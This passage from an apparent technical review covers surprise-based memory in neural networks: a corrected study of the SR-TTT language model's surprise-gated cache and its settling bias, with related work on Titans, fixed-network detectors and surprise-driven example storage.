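*SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (Swamynathan, 2026) corrects a paper from March 2026 and provides the most direct test of using surprise to decide what to store. SR-TTT is a small language model with a memory that changes as it reads and a cache that keeps exact copies of surprising tokens. A token counts as surprising if the memory's squared error on it exceeds a running estimate of the 95th percentile. The original paper reported that the cache helped the model find information hidden in long texts. Swamynathan found that an evaluation mistake had let the model copy the answer from its own input, and retracted the claim.

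In the corrected tests, the model had to recall eight digits hidden in a collection of children's stories. It never reproduced all eight, with or without the cache. The cache held at most 1% of the digits when they appeared a tenth of the way through the text, but between 49% and 66% when they appeared halfway through texts of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens.

Swamynathan attributes this to a settling period. At the start of a text, the memory has learned nothing, so its error is high on every token and the digits don't stand out. Suppose ordinary tokens have an average error of 10 at first, with a standard deviation of 2, and the digits have an error of 12. The 95th percentile is about 13.3, so the digits fall below it. Once the average has fallen to 2 and the standard deviation to 0.5, digits with an error of 8 stand out easily, even though their error has also fallen.

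The cache has limited space, so later tokens could also have pushed the early digits out. But the share of digits that qualified for storage fell during training, from about 38% to between 7% and 9%, as Swamynathan moved them earlier in the text. This supports the settling explanation, although settling doesn't explain why storage was best in the middle of the text and not at the end, when the memory had had the most time to settle.

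Even when Swamynathan forced all the digits into the cache, the model still failed all 450 trials for each of two versions, because it couldn't tell which stored digit came next. The experiments also used only one training run of a 15.8-million-parameter model and one kind of hidden information.

Swamynathan suggests that Titans may have the same bias, because a squared-error loss and the size of its gradient rise together. This always holds for a memory with a single matrix and keys of equal length. In a deeper memory, the gradient can fail to grow with the loss, as in the two-pixel autoencoder when the code was zero. Titans also has no cut-off that early tokens must pass, so large errors at the start of a text might make it store too much there instead of too little.

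### Surprise in a fixed network

A fixed network settles only during training, so the order in which images arrive during use can't affect their scores. De Vita and colleagues suspected that their driving network had not finished settling, though Montazeran and Köthe's Glow models sometimes worked well before training ended.

A related bias can remain even when the weights never change. A fixed language model has little context for the first words of a text, so it usually predicts them less accurately than later ones. A single threshold would then flag too many ordinary words at the start or miss unusual words later. Swamynathan proposes comparing each token's surprise with what is normal at its position. A fixed detector could make the same comparison for positions in a text, or for product types that differ in how hard they are to reconstruct.

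If gradient size always rises with loss, the two rank inputs identically, and a fixed detector gains nothing from the backward pass. In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, Mouchon (2026) measured surprise without a backward pass, using the prediction error of a small network trained to predict a fixed image encoder's features from a partly hidden view. This error separated familiar image classes from new ones with AUROCs between 0.93 and 1.0. Mouchon didn't compare it with a gradient score.

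Mouchon also used the error to choose which examples to store while a classifier learned 1,000 ImageNet classes in sequence. Storing only the surprising examples halved the storage. The classifier's final accuracy on the oldest classes was 84.2%, compared with 83.7% when it stored everything, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a single run.
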